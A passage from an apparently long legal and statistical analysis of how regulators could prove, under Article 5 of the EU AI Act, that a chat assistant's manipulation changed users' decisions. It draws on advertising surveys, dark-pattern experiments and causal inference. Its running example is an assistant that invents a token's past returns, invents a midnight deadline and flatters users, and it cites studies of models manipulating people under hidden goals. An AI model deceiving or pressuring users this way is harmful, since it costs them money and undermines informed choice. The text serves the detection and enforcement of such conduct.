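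1. The expert divided 432 people into two groups. Neither they nor the interviewers knew who had commissioned the survey or why.
2. The test group looked at Night Time Strength as it would appear in a shop. The control group looked at Mylanta Extra Strength.
3. Both groups answered the same questions. Interviewers first asked about the label's main message, and then whether it communicated anything about how long relief would last. Only people who said yes had to explain what.
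4. The expert subtracted the control group's result from the test group's. About 30% of the test group thought relief lasted all night, against less than 5% of the control group, so the net figure was 25%.

Lawyers call the control group's share "noise". It represents people who are guessing, or who would expect all-night relief from any antacid. With random assignment, the net figure is the effect on what people believe, in percentage points.

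Johnson & Johnson-Merck objected that fewer than 5% of respondents had mentioned all-night relief when asked specifically about the name. The Third Circuit looked at the answers to all the questions and noted that 60% of the people who saw an all-night message had referred to the name. Since 60% of 25% is 15%, it attributed at least 15 points to the name and held that this was enough to make Novartis likely to win at trial. This calculation is weaker than the original subtraction because it assumes that people who mentioned the name got the idea from it, and people are often wrong about where their impressions come from.

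### The percentages that courts have accepted

The Third Circuit compared its figures with those in earlier false-advertising cases:

| Case | Share misled | How the courts treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck (2002) | 25% by the name and label, 15% by the name | Enough |
| McNeilab v. American Home Products (1980) | 23% | Enough |
| Church & Dwight v. S.C. Johnson (1994) | 21% to 34% | Would be enough |
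| Johnson & Johnson-Merck v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer (1994) | 20% | Assumed to be enough, without a decision |
| Coca-Cola v. Tropicana (1982) | 7.5% | Too low for the trial court, which lost on appeal |

Practitioners have drawn a rule of thumb from such rulings. *Surveying the Truth* (2016), a presentation for lawyers by the consultancy Analysis Group, says a "significant" share generally means about 20% of consumers after subtracting noise. No court has made this a fixed threshold.

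The 7.5% figure, from Coca-Cola's case over a Tropicana advert, is a doubtful precedent. The Third Circuit cited it to support a low threshold, but Diamond and colleagues list the appeal decision in the Tropicana case as resting on other grounds. The case also shows how much the count depends on how people's answers are interpreted. Coca-Cola's expert concluded that 43% of respondents thought the advert presented the juice as freshly squeezed, while the trial judge counted no more than 15% from the same answers.

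A company may lose even if its survey shows that a high enough percentage of consumers were misled. When Bacardi sold a rum called Havana Club, its rival Pernod produced a survey in which the name led 18% of consumers to believe that the rum or its ingredients came from Cuba. But the label also read "Havana Club brand Puerto Rican Rum", according to Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence*. In 2011 the Third Circuit held that the label as a whole could not mislead any reasonable consumer, and it disregarded the survey. Until then, only one appeals ruling had supported this defence, and other courts had not followed it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012).

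The company behind a chat assistant might make the same argument by pointing to a notice under the chat box that the assistant can make mistakes. The comparison is weak because Bacardi's label corrected the exact point people had wrong, whereas the investor would not learn from a general warning that his token's past returns were invented. The FTC's policy statement also says that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message.

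### How companies attack the surveys

Companies that dispute a survey usually start by criticising its questions. In the 1994 case, Rorer had advertised Maalox as "the strongest antacid there is". Liquid Maalox was the strongest in laboratory tests, but it did not relieve symptoms better than its rival. Interviewers reminded shoppers that the advert had called Maalox tablets the strongest and asked what that meant to them. The trial judge gave the answers no weight because the question drew attention to the disputed phrase, and the only correct answer, that "strongest" means strongest, would have sounded unhelpful.

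Johnson & Johnson-Merck lost its case against Rorer, even though an internal Rorer document had set the goal of convincing consumers that the product gave "superior relief". The Third Circuit said that this kind of intention was common among antacid makers and that evidence of it could not replace proof that consumers were misled. The FTC, by contrast, could have used the document to presume that the claim was material.

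A list of possible answers can also mislead. In a shampoo case that Diamond and colleagues discuss, each of 900 women had tried one brand. A survey asked viewers of the advert how many brands each woman had tried, and offered "one", "two", "three", "four" and "five or more". Four of the five options were too high, and 95% of those who answered chose one of those four. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because some people agree with whatever they hear. Researchers have estimated that this inflates agreement by about 10%.

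A control group may not solve this. Diamond and colleagues argue that a leading question cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups, because both groups answer it. In 2002 the Third Circuit declined to go that far, since the question might affect the test group more. The court seems right, because subtracting the control group's result removes only the bias that both groups share. If an interviewer asks whether relief lasts all night, someone who is guessing has a reason to say yes after seeing the words "Night Time" but not after seeing "Extra Strength".

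Critics also attack the control, which should match the disputed advert in everything except the feature under examination. If the control contains the same misleading feature, subtracting its result removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. If it is less appealing than the advert, they may blame the false claim for a difference caused by the control's weaker appeal.

Companies can also argue that researchers asked the wrong people. Rorer's opponents interviewed shoppers who had used an antacid in the previous six months, because they would have learned little about the product's audience from people who never buy antacids. Similarly, a survey of all adults would be a poor guide to how a companion app affects the people who use it every night.

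### Applying the method to a chat assistant

An assistant has no single message to test, but researchers could test the investor's conversation as if it were an advert. They could show 500 people the original transcript and another 500 a copy without the false returns, then compare what each group believes about the token. The study would be cheap to run and easy for a court to follow. But the participants would be reading someone else's conversation, in which the assistant chose its reassurances to answer the investor's doubts.

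Alternatively, participants can hold their own conversations with either the assistant as sold or a version modified to stop it inventing returns. The result is harder to interpret because the experiment then compares two systems instead of two texts. Suppose the original assistant invents returns in 300 of 1,000 conversations, and 90 more people in that group than in the other come to believe that the token has a strong record. That is 9% of all users in the group, or 30% of those who received false returns if the false returns account for the whole difference. Both percentages would be correct, but the company would quote the lower one and the regulator the higher one.

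The questions would have to change too. An article in the National Law Review advises researchers to ask what an advert says about a product rather than what respondents believe, since advertisers are responsible only for how people interpret their adverts. Article 5 protects a person's ability to make an informed decision, so the questions would have to cover what users believe after the conversation. The control group would then have to account for what users believed beforehand.

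Even a good measure of belief would not give the regulator proof that behaviour changed. The Mylanta survey did not show that anyone bought the antacid because they expected it to work all night. In American cases, a presumption or separate evidence of materiality can fill that gap, but Article 5 contains no such presumption. Another article in the National Law Review applies the same subtraction to purchase preferences. In its example, 47% of people who see the false claims prefer the product, compared with 20% of those who don't see them, so the claims account for 27 of the 47 points. A stated preference is closer to a decision than a belief is, but saying that one would buy a token is still very different from transferring €18,000.

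American law, like the UCPD, does not require significant harm, and American cases offer even less help with it. The FTC treats injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept" because injury is likely if people would have chosen differently without the deception. A competitor has to show likely damage to its own business.

A regulator could still keep most of the survey's design: random assignment, a control that differs only in the disputed technique, neutral questions, participants who resemble real users, and subtraction of the control group's result. It would also need to record what participants did. The 15% and 20% figures are harder to reuse because they count people who received a false message, and many of those people might have made the same decision anyway.

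## Dark-pattern experiments and enforcement cases

Dark patterns are interface designs that push users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Experiments on them record what people do, whereas American false-advertising surveys mostly record what people believe after seeing a claim. Researchers randomly assign people to different screens presenting the same offer and count how many in each group accept it. Companies run similar tests on their own customers, and the FTC has cited one company's tests against it.

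### The first large experiments

The founding work is Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They asked just under 2,000 American adults about their attitudes to privacy, then offered them an identity-theft protection service that would cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month after a free period. The participants believed that their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but nobody took any payment and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. Each participant saw one of three designs:

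| Design | What participants saw | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A choice between accepting and declining | 11.3% |
| Mild | A recommended "accept" button next to "other options"; to decline, people then had to state that they did not want to protect their data | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The mild design, then screens about identity theft with a forced wait, and finally a confusingly worded question | 41.9% |

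The mild design therefore added 14.5 percentage points and the aggressive design 30.6. The second figure may be a little too high because more people abandoned the aggressive version partway through. If they left to escape the offer, a calculation that ignores them overstates how well the design worked.

The aggressive design put people in a worse mood, but the mild one more than doubled acceptance without causing such a backlash. A regulator that relied on customer complaints might therefore miss designs like the mild one. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated ones.

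In a second experiment, with almost 4,000 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the patterns separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Emotionally loaded wording and claims about other customers' behaviour worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act at once did not increase acceptance. Price made little difference in either experiment.

The result for urgent messages is only weak evidence in favour of the company whose assistant told an investor that a crypto offer closed at midnight. The participants saw a standard message about a service they had not asked for, whereas the investor had spent an evening discussing his savings with the assistant before it mentioned a deadline.

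These experiments do not show whether the extra subscribers made a mistake. Some may have wanted the service and needed prompting. The indifference to price suggests that many did not think the offer through, but it does not show which ones.

### Testing whether people choose against their own interests

The *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2022), commissioned by the European Commission, examined both the prevalence and the effects of dark patterns. It reported at least one dark pattern on 97% of the popular websites and apps that the researchers checked. Hidden information and misleading visual emphasis were the most common, followed by preselected options. The 97% figure measures how widely traders use these designs, not how many customers they influence.

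For that, the researchers ran an experiment with 7,430 people in six EU countries. The fullest account is by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, in *The transaction test* (2026), who describe the method in two steps:

1. Participants state how much protection of their personal data is worth to them, on a scale from nothing to €5 or more.
2. They choose between two entertainment packages. One protects their data. The other sells it to third parties and costs less, but the discount is always €2.50 smaller than the value they gave in the first step.

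Participants therefore lose out, by their own account, if they take the cheaper package. They earned €5 if their choice matched their earlier answer and €0.50 if it did not. The researchers compared the share of inconsistent choices under a plain design and under three dark patterns. The first hid the information about data behind three dots, the second added an emotional promotional message, and the third combined that message with a picture matched to the participant's gender and personality.

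38% of people chose inconsistently under the plain design, compared with 47% under the dark patterns. Hidden information had the largest effect, about 12 percentage points. The personalised version added about 10 points and the emotional message 6, but the difference between those two could be due to chance.

Bogliacino and colleagues used one-sided statistical tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction and are therefore easier to pass. The more usual two-sided 95% confidence interval for the emotional message runs from just below zero to about 12 points, so a company could fairly call that result inconclusive. The interval for hidden information, roughly 6 to 18 points, is much harder to dismiss.

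The researchers also tried to represent the average and vulnerable consumers of EU law. They paid half the participants to explain their choice, to represent the attentive average consumer. The others lost money for every second they took, which was meant to make them temporarily vulnerable. The hurried group made more inconsistent choices than the attentive group under both the plain design (45%) and the dark patterns (51%), but the gap between the two designs was smaller. Bogliacino and colleagues suspect that hurrying had already led the most susceptible people to choose badly, which left fewer for the dark patterns to affect.

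This matters for Article 5(1)(b), the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. A regulator that looked only at percentage-point effects might conclude that a technique hardly harms vulnerable users, even though they do worse than everyone else with or without it. A countdown is also a poor substitute for the vulnerabilities listed in the Act, because a healthy adult in a hurry may not react like someone with dementia or unmanageable debts.

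A confirmation page did not help. After choosing, some participants saw a summary of their choice and could change it, but 47% of the attentive group still ended up with an inconsistent choice. A provider should therefore not expect much credit for adding an "are you sure?" message to a chat. The seven-day wait in *Compass Banca* is a different remedy because it would have given customers time to ask someone else for advice.

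In 2025 the researchers ran a follow-up with 409 people in Italy. This time they assigned each participant a value for data protection and paid them according to how good a deal they chose, so nobody could misstate their preferences or revise them. They also used the same style of emotional design to promote the worse package in one case and the better package in the other.

| Design | Share choosing the worse package | Difference from plain design |
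|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36% | |
| Hidden information | 79% | +43 points |
| Emotional design promoting the worse package | 53% | +17 points |
| Emotional design promoting the better package | 21% | −16 points |

Both emotional designs changed behaviour by a similar amount, but only one led people to a worse deal. An experiment that measured only the change in behaviour would have produced similar evidence against both. This is the strongest argument for Bogliacino and colleagues' method. It also applies to Article 5, which requires both an impaired ability to make an informed decision and a different decision.

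The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Hidden information added 12 points in the first experiment and 43 in the second. In a separate experiment with lotteries, the dark patterns added only about 4 points. A regulator could not safely apply a figure from one of these studies to another product.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* page lists the original study among the sources for the 2024 review of consumer law that preceded the proposed Act. But according to Freshfields, the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board warned that the review's quantitative analysis relied mainly on opinion data and that the review should not call its evidence robust.

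### The cases against Epic Games and Amazon

Epic Games makes Fortnite, an online game in which players buy outfits and other items. In December 2022 it agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC allegations that a single button press could charge players while the game was loading or waking from sleep mode, or when they only wanted to preview an item. The agency also alleged that Epic had ignored more than a million complaints and repeated warnings from its employees, and had used internal tests to make the options for cancelling purchases and getting refunds harder to find.

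A million complaints are good evidence that a company knew about a problem, but they don't reliably measure how many purchases were unwanted. Many players never complain, some complain more than once, and a few regret purchases they intended to make. Epic settled, so no court had to estimate the number of unwanted purchases.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets fined Epic about €1.1 million over Fortnite in 2024. Its objections included advertisements that told children to "get it now" or "buy now". Directly urging children to buy is on the blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so the authority did not have to prove that those advertisements caused any child to buy something.

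The FTC's case against Amazon concerned Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and video streaming and renews automatically. In June 2023, the agency filed a complaint alleging that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent. Fortune (2025) reported that some checkout buttons did not make it clear that completing a purchase also meant joining Prime. Customers who wanted to cancel had to get through several pages in a process that Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

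Much of the evidence came from Amazon's own files. According to the allegations summarised by Willkie (2025), internal documents frequently referred to "accidental" sign-ups, and employees had asked for a fix. The FTC quoted staff as calling subscription driving "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". According to Keller and Heckman, it also claimed that executives had "slowed, avoided, and even undid" interface changes because clearer screens would cost money.

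In 2022 Business Insider reported, from leaked documents, that Prime cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017, after Amazon introduced a new cancellation process called Iliad. This is a comparison over time, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised test. Members might have stayed because the new process wore them down or because Prime had added something they liked. A 14% fall in cancellations also doesn't mean that 14% of members wanted to leave and failed.

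On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a federal law on online subscriptions, by collecting billing information before disclosing all the important terms, according to the court order reproduced by OpenClassActions. That breach depends on when the information appears, and the FTC did not have to show that the timing affected anybody's decision. The judge left for trial the question of whether cancellation was "simple", as the law requires.

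Amazon settled the FTC's lawsuit over Prime enrollment and cancellation for $2.5 billion, days into the trial. The settlement consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon and its executives admitted no guilt, and the company maintained that it works hard to make joining and leaving simple, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). Because the case settled, no court decided how many members had joined by mistake or how many would have left sooner if leaving had been easier.

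The settlement provided automatic refunds for people who had joined Prime through the disputed screens and then used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. This rule is a rough way to identify people who never meant to join. It misses those who signed up by accident and then used the free delivery, and it includes those who joined deliberately and forgot about it.

### What a company's own tests can prove

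In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some customers version A of a page and others version B, then compares what they do. The customers are spending their own money, and there are often very many of them, so the results are more convincing than those of an experiment with paid volunteers.

Suppose a retailer shows 100,000 shoppers its existing checkout button, which doesn't clearly mention a subscription, and another 100,000 a button that does. If 9% subscribe with the existing button and 6% with the clearer one, the existing button produces about 3,000 extra subscriptions per 100,000 shoppers. If the retailer sees this result and keeps the existing button, the test is also evidence of what the retailer wanted the button to do, which could help a regulator prove an objective as well as an effect under Article 5.

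The retailer might reply that the new wording put off people who would have enjoyed the subscription. The regulator would then want records of what the extra subscribers did next, such as how many cancelled as soon as they noticed the first charge. A company that only measures sales and retention may have no data on what its customers understood.

Outsiders rarely see these tests. Lewis Silkin's *European consumer body calls for action on dark patterns* reports that a European consumer organisation has therefore urged authorities to demand full information about any behavioural experiments a company used to design an interface. Such demands would make cases much easier to prove, but they could also discourage companies from testing designs they suspect are harmful. Authorities could reduce that risk by treating a failure to test an obviously risky design as a lack of proper precaution.

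### Removing one sentence from a conversation

These comparisons are convincing because researchers can change one button or message and leave the rest of the page alone. A provider could do something similar in a chat by having software randomly send or delete the sentence whenever the investor's assistant was about to write that the offer closed at midnight. Up to that point, the two groups of users would have had the same kinds of conversation, so a later difference in purchases would be due to the deadline. In chats where the software deleted the sentence, it would have to keep deleting mentions of the deadline, because the assistant might repeat it.

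The result would include everything that followed from the sentence. A user who reads about the deadline may ask how to pay quickly, while one who doesn't may ask about fees and be put off by the answer. This is acceptable for a regulator, because real users experience the sentence together with the replies it leads to. But the two conversations may differ in many ways after that sentence, whereas the two checkout pages differ only in a button.

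The effect of a sentence can also depend on what came before it. Suppose 8% of users buy the token when the assistant is honest, 9% when it adds only the false deadline, 12% when it adds only the false returns, and 18% when it uses both. The deadline adds 1 percentage point in an otherwise honest conversation and 6 points after the false returns. If the assistant on the market uses both, the relevant figure is 6 points, and a provider that tested the deadline alone would wrongly conclude that it was almost harmless.

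An assistant may also mention a deadline gently to one user and bluntly to another, whereas everyone in a given group of the Commission's experiment saw the same promotional message. Randomly deleting deadlines would measure their average effect across all these versions, but the sentence the investor read could have been much more or less persuasive than average. Benchmarks that detect dark patterns in a model's replies can measure how often such sentences occur, but not what users do after reading them.

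The hardest problem is that a conversation can change what people want. Bogliacino and colleagues acknowledge that their test would be biased if a design changed people's preferences. They think this rarely happens with dark patterns, since a website that tricks customers into paying for extra luggage isn't trying to persuade them that it is valuable. A chat assistant often does try to persuade. If the investor said at seven o'clock that he wanted a safe place for his savings and bought the token at ten, the test would count his purchase as inconsistent. But he may have changed his mind for a good reason, such as learning that inflation was eroding his savings.

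Researchers would therefore need to find out what the new preference was based on. They could correct the false returns after the conversation and let participants reverse their purchase at no cost. If many more people backed out than in a group that received an equally long message with no correction, that would suggest the purchases had depended on the false information. This test would be less useful for emotional pressure, which leaves no false statement to correct.

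## Defining the decision a user would otherwise have made

The *counterfactual* is the decision that the man who spent €18,000 on a crypto token would have made under different conditions. If it differs from his actual decision, he took a decision he "would not have otherwise taken". Courts applying the UCPD imagine the same offer without the unfair element, but the AI Act does not specify which conditions to imagine. The man might have had no help, searched the web, asked an adviser at his bank, used an assistant with nothing to sell, or used the same assistant without the invented returns.

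The European Commission's guidance suggests three ways to define the decision a user would otherwise have made. The Commission asks for a causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, which suggests a comparison that removes only the technique. But when discussing deceptive chatbots, it refers to behaviour that would not have happened without "the interaction with the AI system", which suggests removing the whole conversation. It also describes manipulation as leading to decisions people might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". This comparison keeps the technique and changes only what the user knows about it.

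### What each comparison measures

In an experiment, the imagined evening becomes the *comparison condition*, meaning whatever the control group gets in place of the assistant under examination. Suppose researchers randomly divide 6,000 savers into six equal groups. In the group that uses the assistant as sold, 30% buy the token. The other five groups might produce these results:

| What the control group gets | Share who buy | Effect of the assistant as sold | Question this answers |
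|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8% | +22 points | Does the assistant change what people buy? |
| A search engine or static page | 14% | +16 points | Does it add to the influence of information people could find anyway? |
| A qualified human adviser | 5% | +25 points | Do people decide differently from those who get professional advice? |
| A neutral assistant | 12% | +18 points | Does the assistant's aim of selling the token change decisions? |
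| The same assistant without the invented returns | 20% | +10 points | Do the invented returns change decisions? |

All five effects are correct, so a report that an assistant "raised purchases by 18 points" means little until the reader knows what the control group got.

The group with no help shows roughly how many purchases would disappear if the company withdrew its product, which is useful for estimating total harm. But many savers in this group have never heard of the token, so the 22 points include the effect of learning that it exists, which a leaflet could also have had.

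A static page supplies that basic information to everyone, but the result depends on how persuasive the page is. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026), the control group received cards that argued for one side. The cards were unusually effective in a task about food supplements, where they appeared as reviews from focus groups, and the AI model's measured advantage was smallest in that task. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strong cards may be part of the reason. A company could make its assistant's effect look smaller by comparing it with a hard-selling web page.

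The comparison with a human adviser is closest to the question of professional diligence in consumer law, but its result depends on which human the researchers choose. A salesman on commission who invented the same returns might also sell the token to 30% of savers. The measured effect would then be zero, even though both groups had been deceived. Article 5 has no exception for tricks that human sellers also use.

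Using a neutral assistant as the baseline keeps the chat format the same, though the format may not matter much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a book-shopping experiment in which people chose promoted books about as often with a chatbot that only listed them first (26.8%) as with a search engine (22.4%), but far more often with a chatbot told to persuade them (61.2%).

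### Separating manipulation from good arguments

The 18-point increase over the neutral assistant has two parts. Honest salesmanship raises the purchase rate from 12% to 20%, and the invented returns raise it to 30%. Only the second part could count as material distortion, because Article 5 does not prohibit lawful persuasion.

Suppose a competitor's assistant never lies but explains the token's merits so well that 30% of its users also buy. Both assistants would have an effect of 18 points against the neutral one, so a regulator using that comparison could not tell them apart. The first three comparisons in the table have the same weakness. The last comparison takes out the false claims, which lowers the dishonest assistant's figure to 20% and leaves the honest assistant's at 30%. It therefore fits the wording of Article 5(1)(a) best, even though it gives the smallest effect in the table.

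As with the companion chatbot's plea to stay, a changed decision does not by itself make the technique manipulative. The regulator has to show manipulation on other grounds, which is easy if the assistant cited returns that never happened and much harder if it used a warm tone.

Researchers also have to decide what the assistant in the comparison group says in place of the false claim. If it says nothing about past returns, 20% of savers buy, 10 points fewer than with the lie. If it gives the true record, a 40% loss, perhaps only 9% buy, and the effect rises to 21 points. The first comparison isolates the effect of the lie, while the second adds the effect of hearing the truth. The article's wording favours the first because it requires the technique to cause the decision. A regulator could argue for the second if the user had asked about past returns, because an honest assistant would have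 had to answer, and because the Commission's idea of an informed decision includes knowing the risks.

The Commission's phrase "fully aware" suggests another experiment, in which the control group gets the same sales pitch with a warning about it. In a similar test, Salvi and colleagues told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% chose one, and the difference from 61.2% could have been due to chance. This doesn't establish that fully aware users would decide the same way, because someone can know that a book is sponsored without noticing that the chatbot is talking down all the others.

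A warning may also fail because some techniques work even on people who recognise them. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a commentary on an earlier draft of the law, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) give guilt trips as an example. They consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation but caution against relying on it alone. If a guilt trip works equally well on users who have been told about it, this experiment would show no effect, even though removing the guilt trip might show a large one.

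### When the technique is spread through the model

If an assistant invents a return for the token, software can delete the sentence that states it. Often, though, the distortion is spread across many sentences. Without saying anything false, an assistant might describe the token at length and savings accounts in one flat line, attach a caveat to every alternative, and pick up on whatever the user hopes for. It learned these habits in training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model together, so engineers cannot simply switch off the part of the model that produces them.

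The easiest substitute is to tell the model not to use the technique, but it may not fully obey. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In conversations about public policy, 8.8% of its replies still contained a manipulative cue such as an appeal to fear, compared with 30.3% when they told it to use such cues. If the control assistant still manipulates some users, the experiment will tend to understate the technique's effect.

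An instruction can also change more than researchers intended. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to hide their persuasive intent, the chatbots also personalised their recommendations less and described rival books more fully. The share of people choosing a promoted book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, but that fall does not isolate the effect of concealment, because the sales pitch was also weaker.

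Alternatively, a second model could rewrite each reply to remove the technique before the user sees it. Researchers can then check what changed. But the edited replies may be shorter or clumsier, and people may buy less for that reason. A fairer design would have the second model rewrite the replies in both groups and remove the technique in only one group.

The provider could also train a new version of the assistant without the examples or ratings that produced the habit. This comes closest to an assistant that never had the technique. But it is expensive, outsiders cannot do it, and the new version may be worse at answering finance questions.

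None of these methods changes only one thing about the assistant. Researchers can at least compare the two versions for accuracy, length and the number of relevant arguments before anyone uses them. If rewriting and retraining give similar effects, the result is much easier to believe than if researchers had used only one of them.

A model may also replace a forbidden technique with another. An assistant that can no longer mention deadlines may flatter users more, which would make the deadlines look harmless. It therefore makes sense to remove all the suspected techniques together as well as one at a time. The Commission accepts that Article 5(1)(a) covers combinations of techniques with a compound effect.

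*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a poor comparison can mislead. In hypothetical purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with an assistant that had a hidden goal, and in 59.6% with one that also had a list of psychological tactics. With a neutral assistant the figure was 28.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 35.8%. The assistant without the list was also designed to influence people covertly and could find its own ways of doing so, so the similarity between the first two rates doesn't mean that manipulative tactics make no difference. Comparing those rates shows what the list added, but little about what people would have chosen without manipulation.

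### How many buyers were pushed

Suppose the researchers have built a good comparison version, and 30% of savers buy with the technique and 20% without it. The technique then pushed at least 10% of savers into buying, and possibly more.

Statisticians describe this with *potential outcomes*, which are what a saver would do if he met the technique and what he would do if he did not. Savers then fall into four groups: those who buy either way, those who buy only with the technique, those who buy only without it, and those who never buy. An experiment can show only one outcome per person, because nobody can both meet the technique and not meet it. The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference", as *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) recounts.

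The people who buy only without the technique are easy to forget. They might be savers who would have bought the token after a calm explanation, but who become suspicious when the returns sound too good. Let P be the number per 100 savers whom the technique pushes into buying, and D the number whom it puts off. The experiment shows that P − D = 10, so P = 10 + D. D could be as low as 0. It cannot exceed 20, because only 20 savers in 100 buy without the technique. P therefore lies between 10 and 30, and the same experimental result fits all three of these populations:

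| Per 100 savers | Nobody put off | 10 put off | 20 put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy either way | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Pushed into buying | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Put off buying | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Never buy | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Share of the 30 buyers who were pushed | 1/3 | 2/3 | all |

The last row is the *probability of necessity*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined. Here it is the chance that someone who was exposed to the technique and bought would not have bought without it. Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation* that, in a randomised experiment, its lowest possible value is the difference between the two rates divided by the rate with exposure. In this example, that is (30 − 20) / 30, or one third, and the highest possible value is 1. A larger experiment of the same design could not narrow this range.

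The probability would be exactly one third if the technique never put anybody off. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*, or "no prevention". It is reasonable for some harms, such as a poison that never saves a life, but doubtful for sales pressure, which irritates people. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less movement towards the model's position, though the model may have used them on people who were already resisting.

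A company might assume that the technique put nobody off buying, because that assumption gives the lowest figure. A regulator can claim "at least one third" without assuming anything about who was put off. Neither side can show "more likely than not" from these two percentages alone. The minimum is above one half only when the technique more than doubles the purchase rate, a cut-off that courts have often used.

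Data on people's background characteristics can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half the savers are novices, and the technique raises their purchase rate from 10% to 40% but lowers the rate among experienced investors from 30% to 20%. The overall rates are still 20% and 30%. But the technique must have caused at least 30 in 100 novices to buy, so the probability of necessity for a novice who bought is at least three quarters. It also stopped some experienced investors from buying, so the no-prevention assumption is false. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results, since anyone who tries enough ways of dividing people will find an impressive number by chance.

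Records of what people did by choice can also help. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. From the trial alone, the probability that the drug was necessary for a given death could be as low as one eighth. Outside the trial, 2,000 patients choose for themselves, and half take the drug. Thirty die, but only 2 of them were taking it. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 would have died if nobody had taken it. The two extra deaths must be those of the two users, so the probability of necessity is 100%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but a regulator with both an experiment and a company's sales records could do the same calculation, provided that both covered the same kind of users.

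### When opposite effects cancel out

If P and D are equal, the average effect is zero. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of an online test in which half of the users shown each version click. The new version may affect nobody, or it may make half of all users click who otherwise wouldn't, and stop the other half from clicking. Kallus proves that, except in special cases, even a perfect experiment can only set limits on the share of people a change affects badly.

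This could easily happen with a chat assistant that tells people what they want to hear. Suppose half the savers are inclined to buy the token and half are doubtful, and the assistant encourages each in the view they already hold. The share who buy rises from 40% to 50% in the first half and falls from 10% to 0% in the second. Overall, 25% buy with or without the flattery. A company could truthfully report no average effect, even though the assistant had pushed at least 5 savers in every 100 into a risky purchase.

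Researchers would find those people only if they had asked about everyone's inclinations beforehand. Even with before-and-after records, reporting only the net change can hide many individual changes. With Sabour and colleagues' neutral assistant, people switched to a harmful purchase in 28.3% of cases and to the best one in 31.7%. The net improvement was about 3 points, but the choice changed for better or worse in 60% of cases. Some of those people might have changed their minds without any assistant, so these figures don't measure its effect.

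The law should not let the effects on the two groups offset each other. A saver who loses €18,000 is no better off because flattery kept a stranger out of the market, and Article 5 covers the distortion of one person's behaviour as well as a group's. But most techniques with no average effect may well do nothing, so a zero average is not a sign of hidden harm. A regulator who suspects harm needs evidence of whose behaviour the technique changed.

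### Whether anyone can know what one person would have done

Some statisticians object to reasoning about individual counterfactuals at all. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to base medical treatment on what would have happened to a patient under the treatment he did not get. Nobody can observe that outcome, so claims about it can't be checked. Dawid and Senn prefer standard decision theory, which compares the expected results of each available treatment. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), the dispute with Pearl is more than two decades old and has recently revived. That paper takes up Dawid's criticism but tries to build a better theory of counterfactuals from it.

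Part of the disagreement is about whether there is a fact about what each person would otherwise have done. The four kinds of savers exist only if each person's two outcomes are fixed. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) argues that without this assumption, individual counterfactuals are generally impossible to learn because they are themselves random. This argument is somewhat persuasive for chat assistants, which usually choose their words partly at random. If the investor had used the clean version of the assistant on ten identical evenings, he might have had ten different conversations and bought the token after two of them. He would then have had a 20% chance of buying it, with no single answer to what he "would have" done.

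The objection matters less than it seems for much of a regulator's work. The Commission asks only for a likely effect, which an experiment can show without revealing what any particular user would otherwise have done. Deciding whether a company may keep selling an assistant that behaves in a certain way also resembles choosing a treatment, which Dawid and Senn would base on expected results. The regulator can compare 30% with 20% without determining which buyers the assistant influenced.

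The objection is stronger under Denmark's stricter test, which depends on what this particular man would probably have done. The investor's probability of necessity is at least one third if the regulator treats him as a typical saver, and at least three quarters if it treats him as a novice. Both figures are correct, and the regulator cannot use statistics to decide which group he belongs in. It would also need evidence about the man himself, such as his investment history or a chat log in which he refuses to buy until the assistant produces the invented returns.

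## Randomised experiments with single conversations

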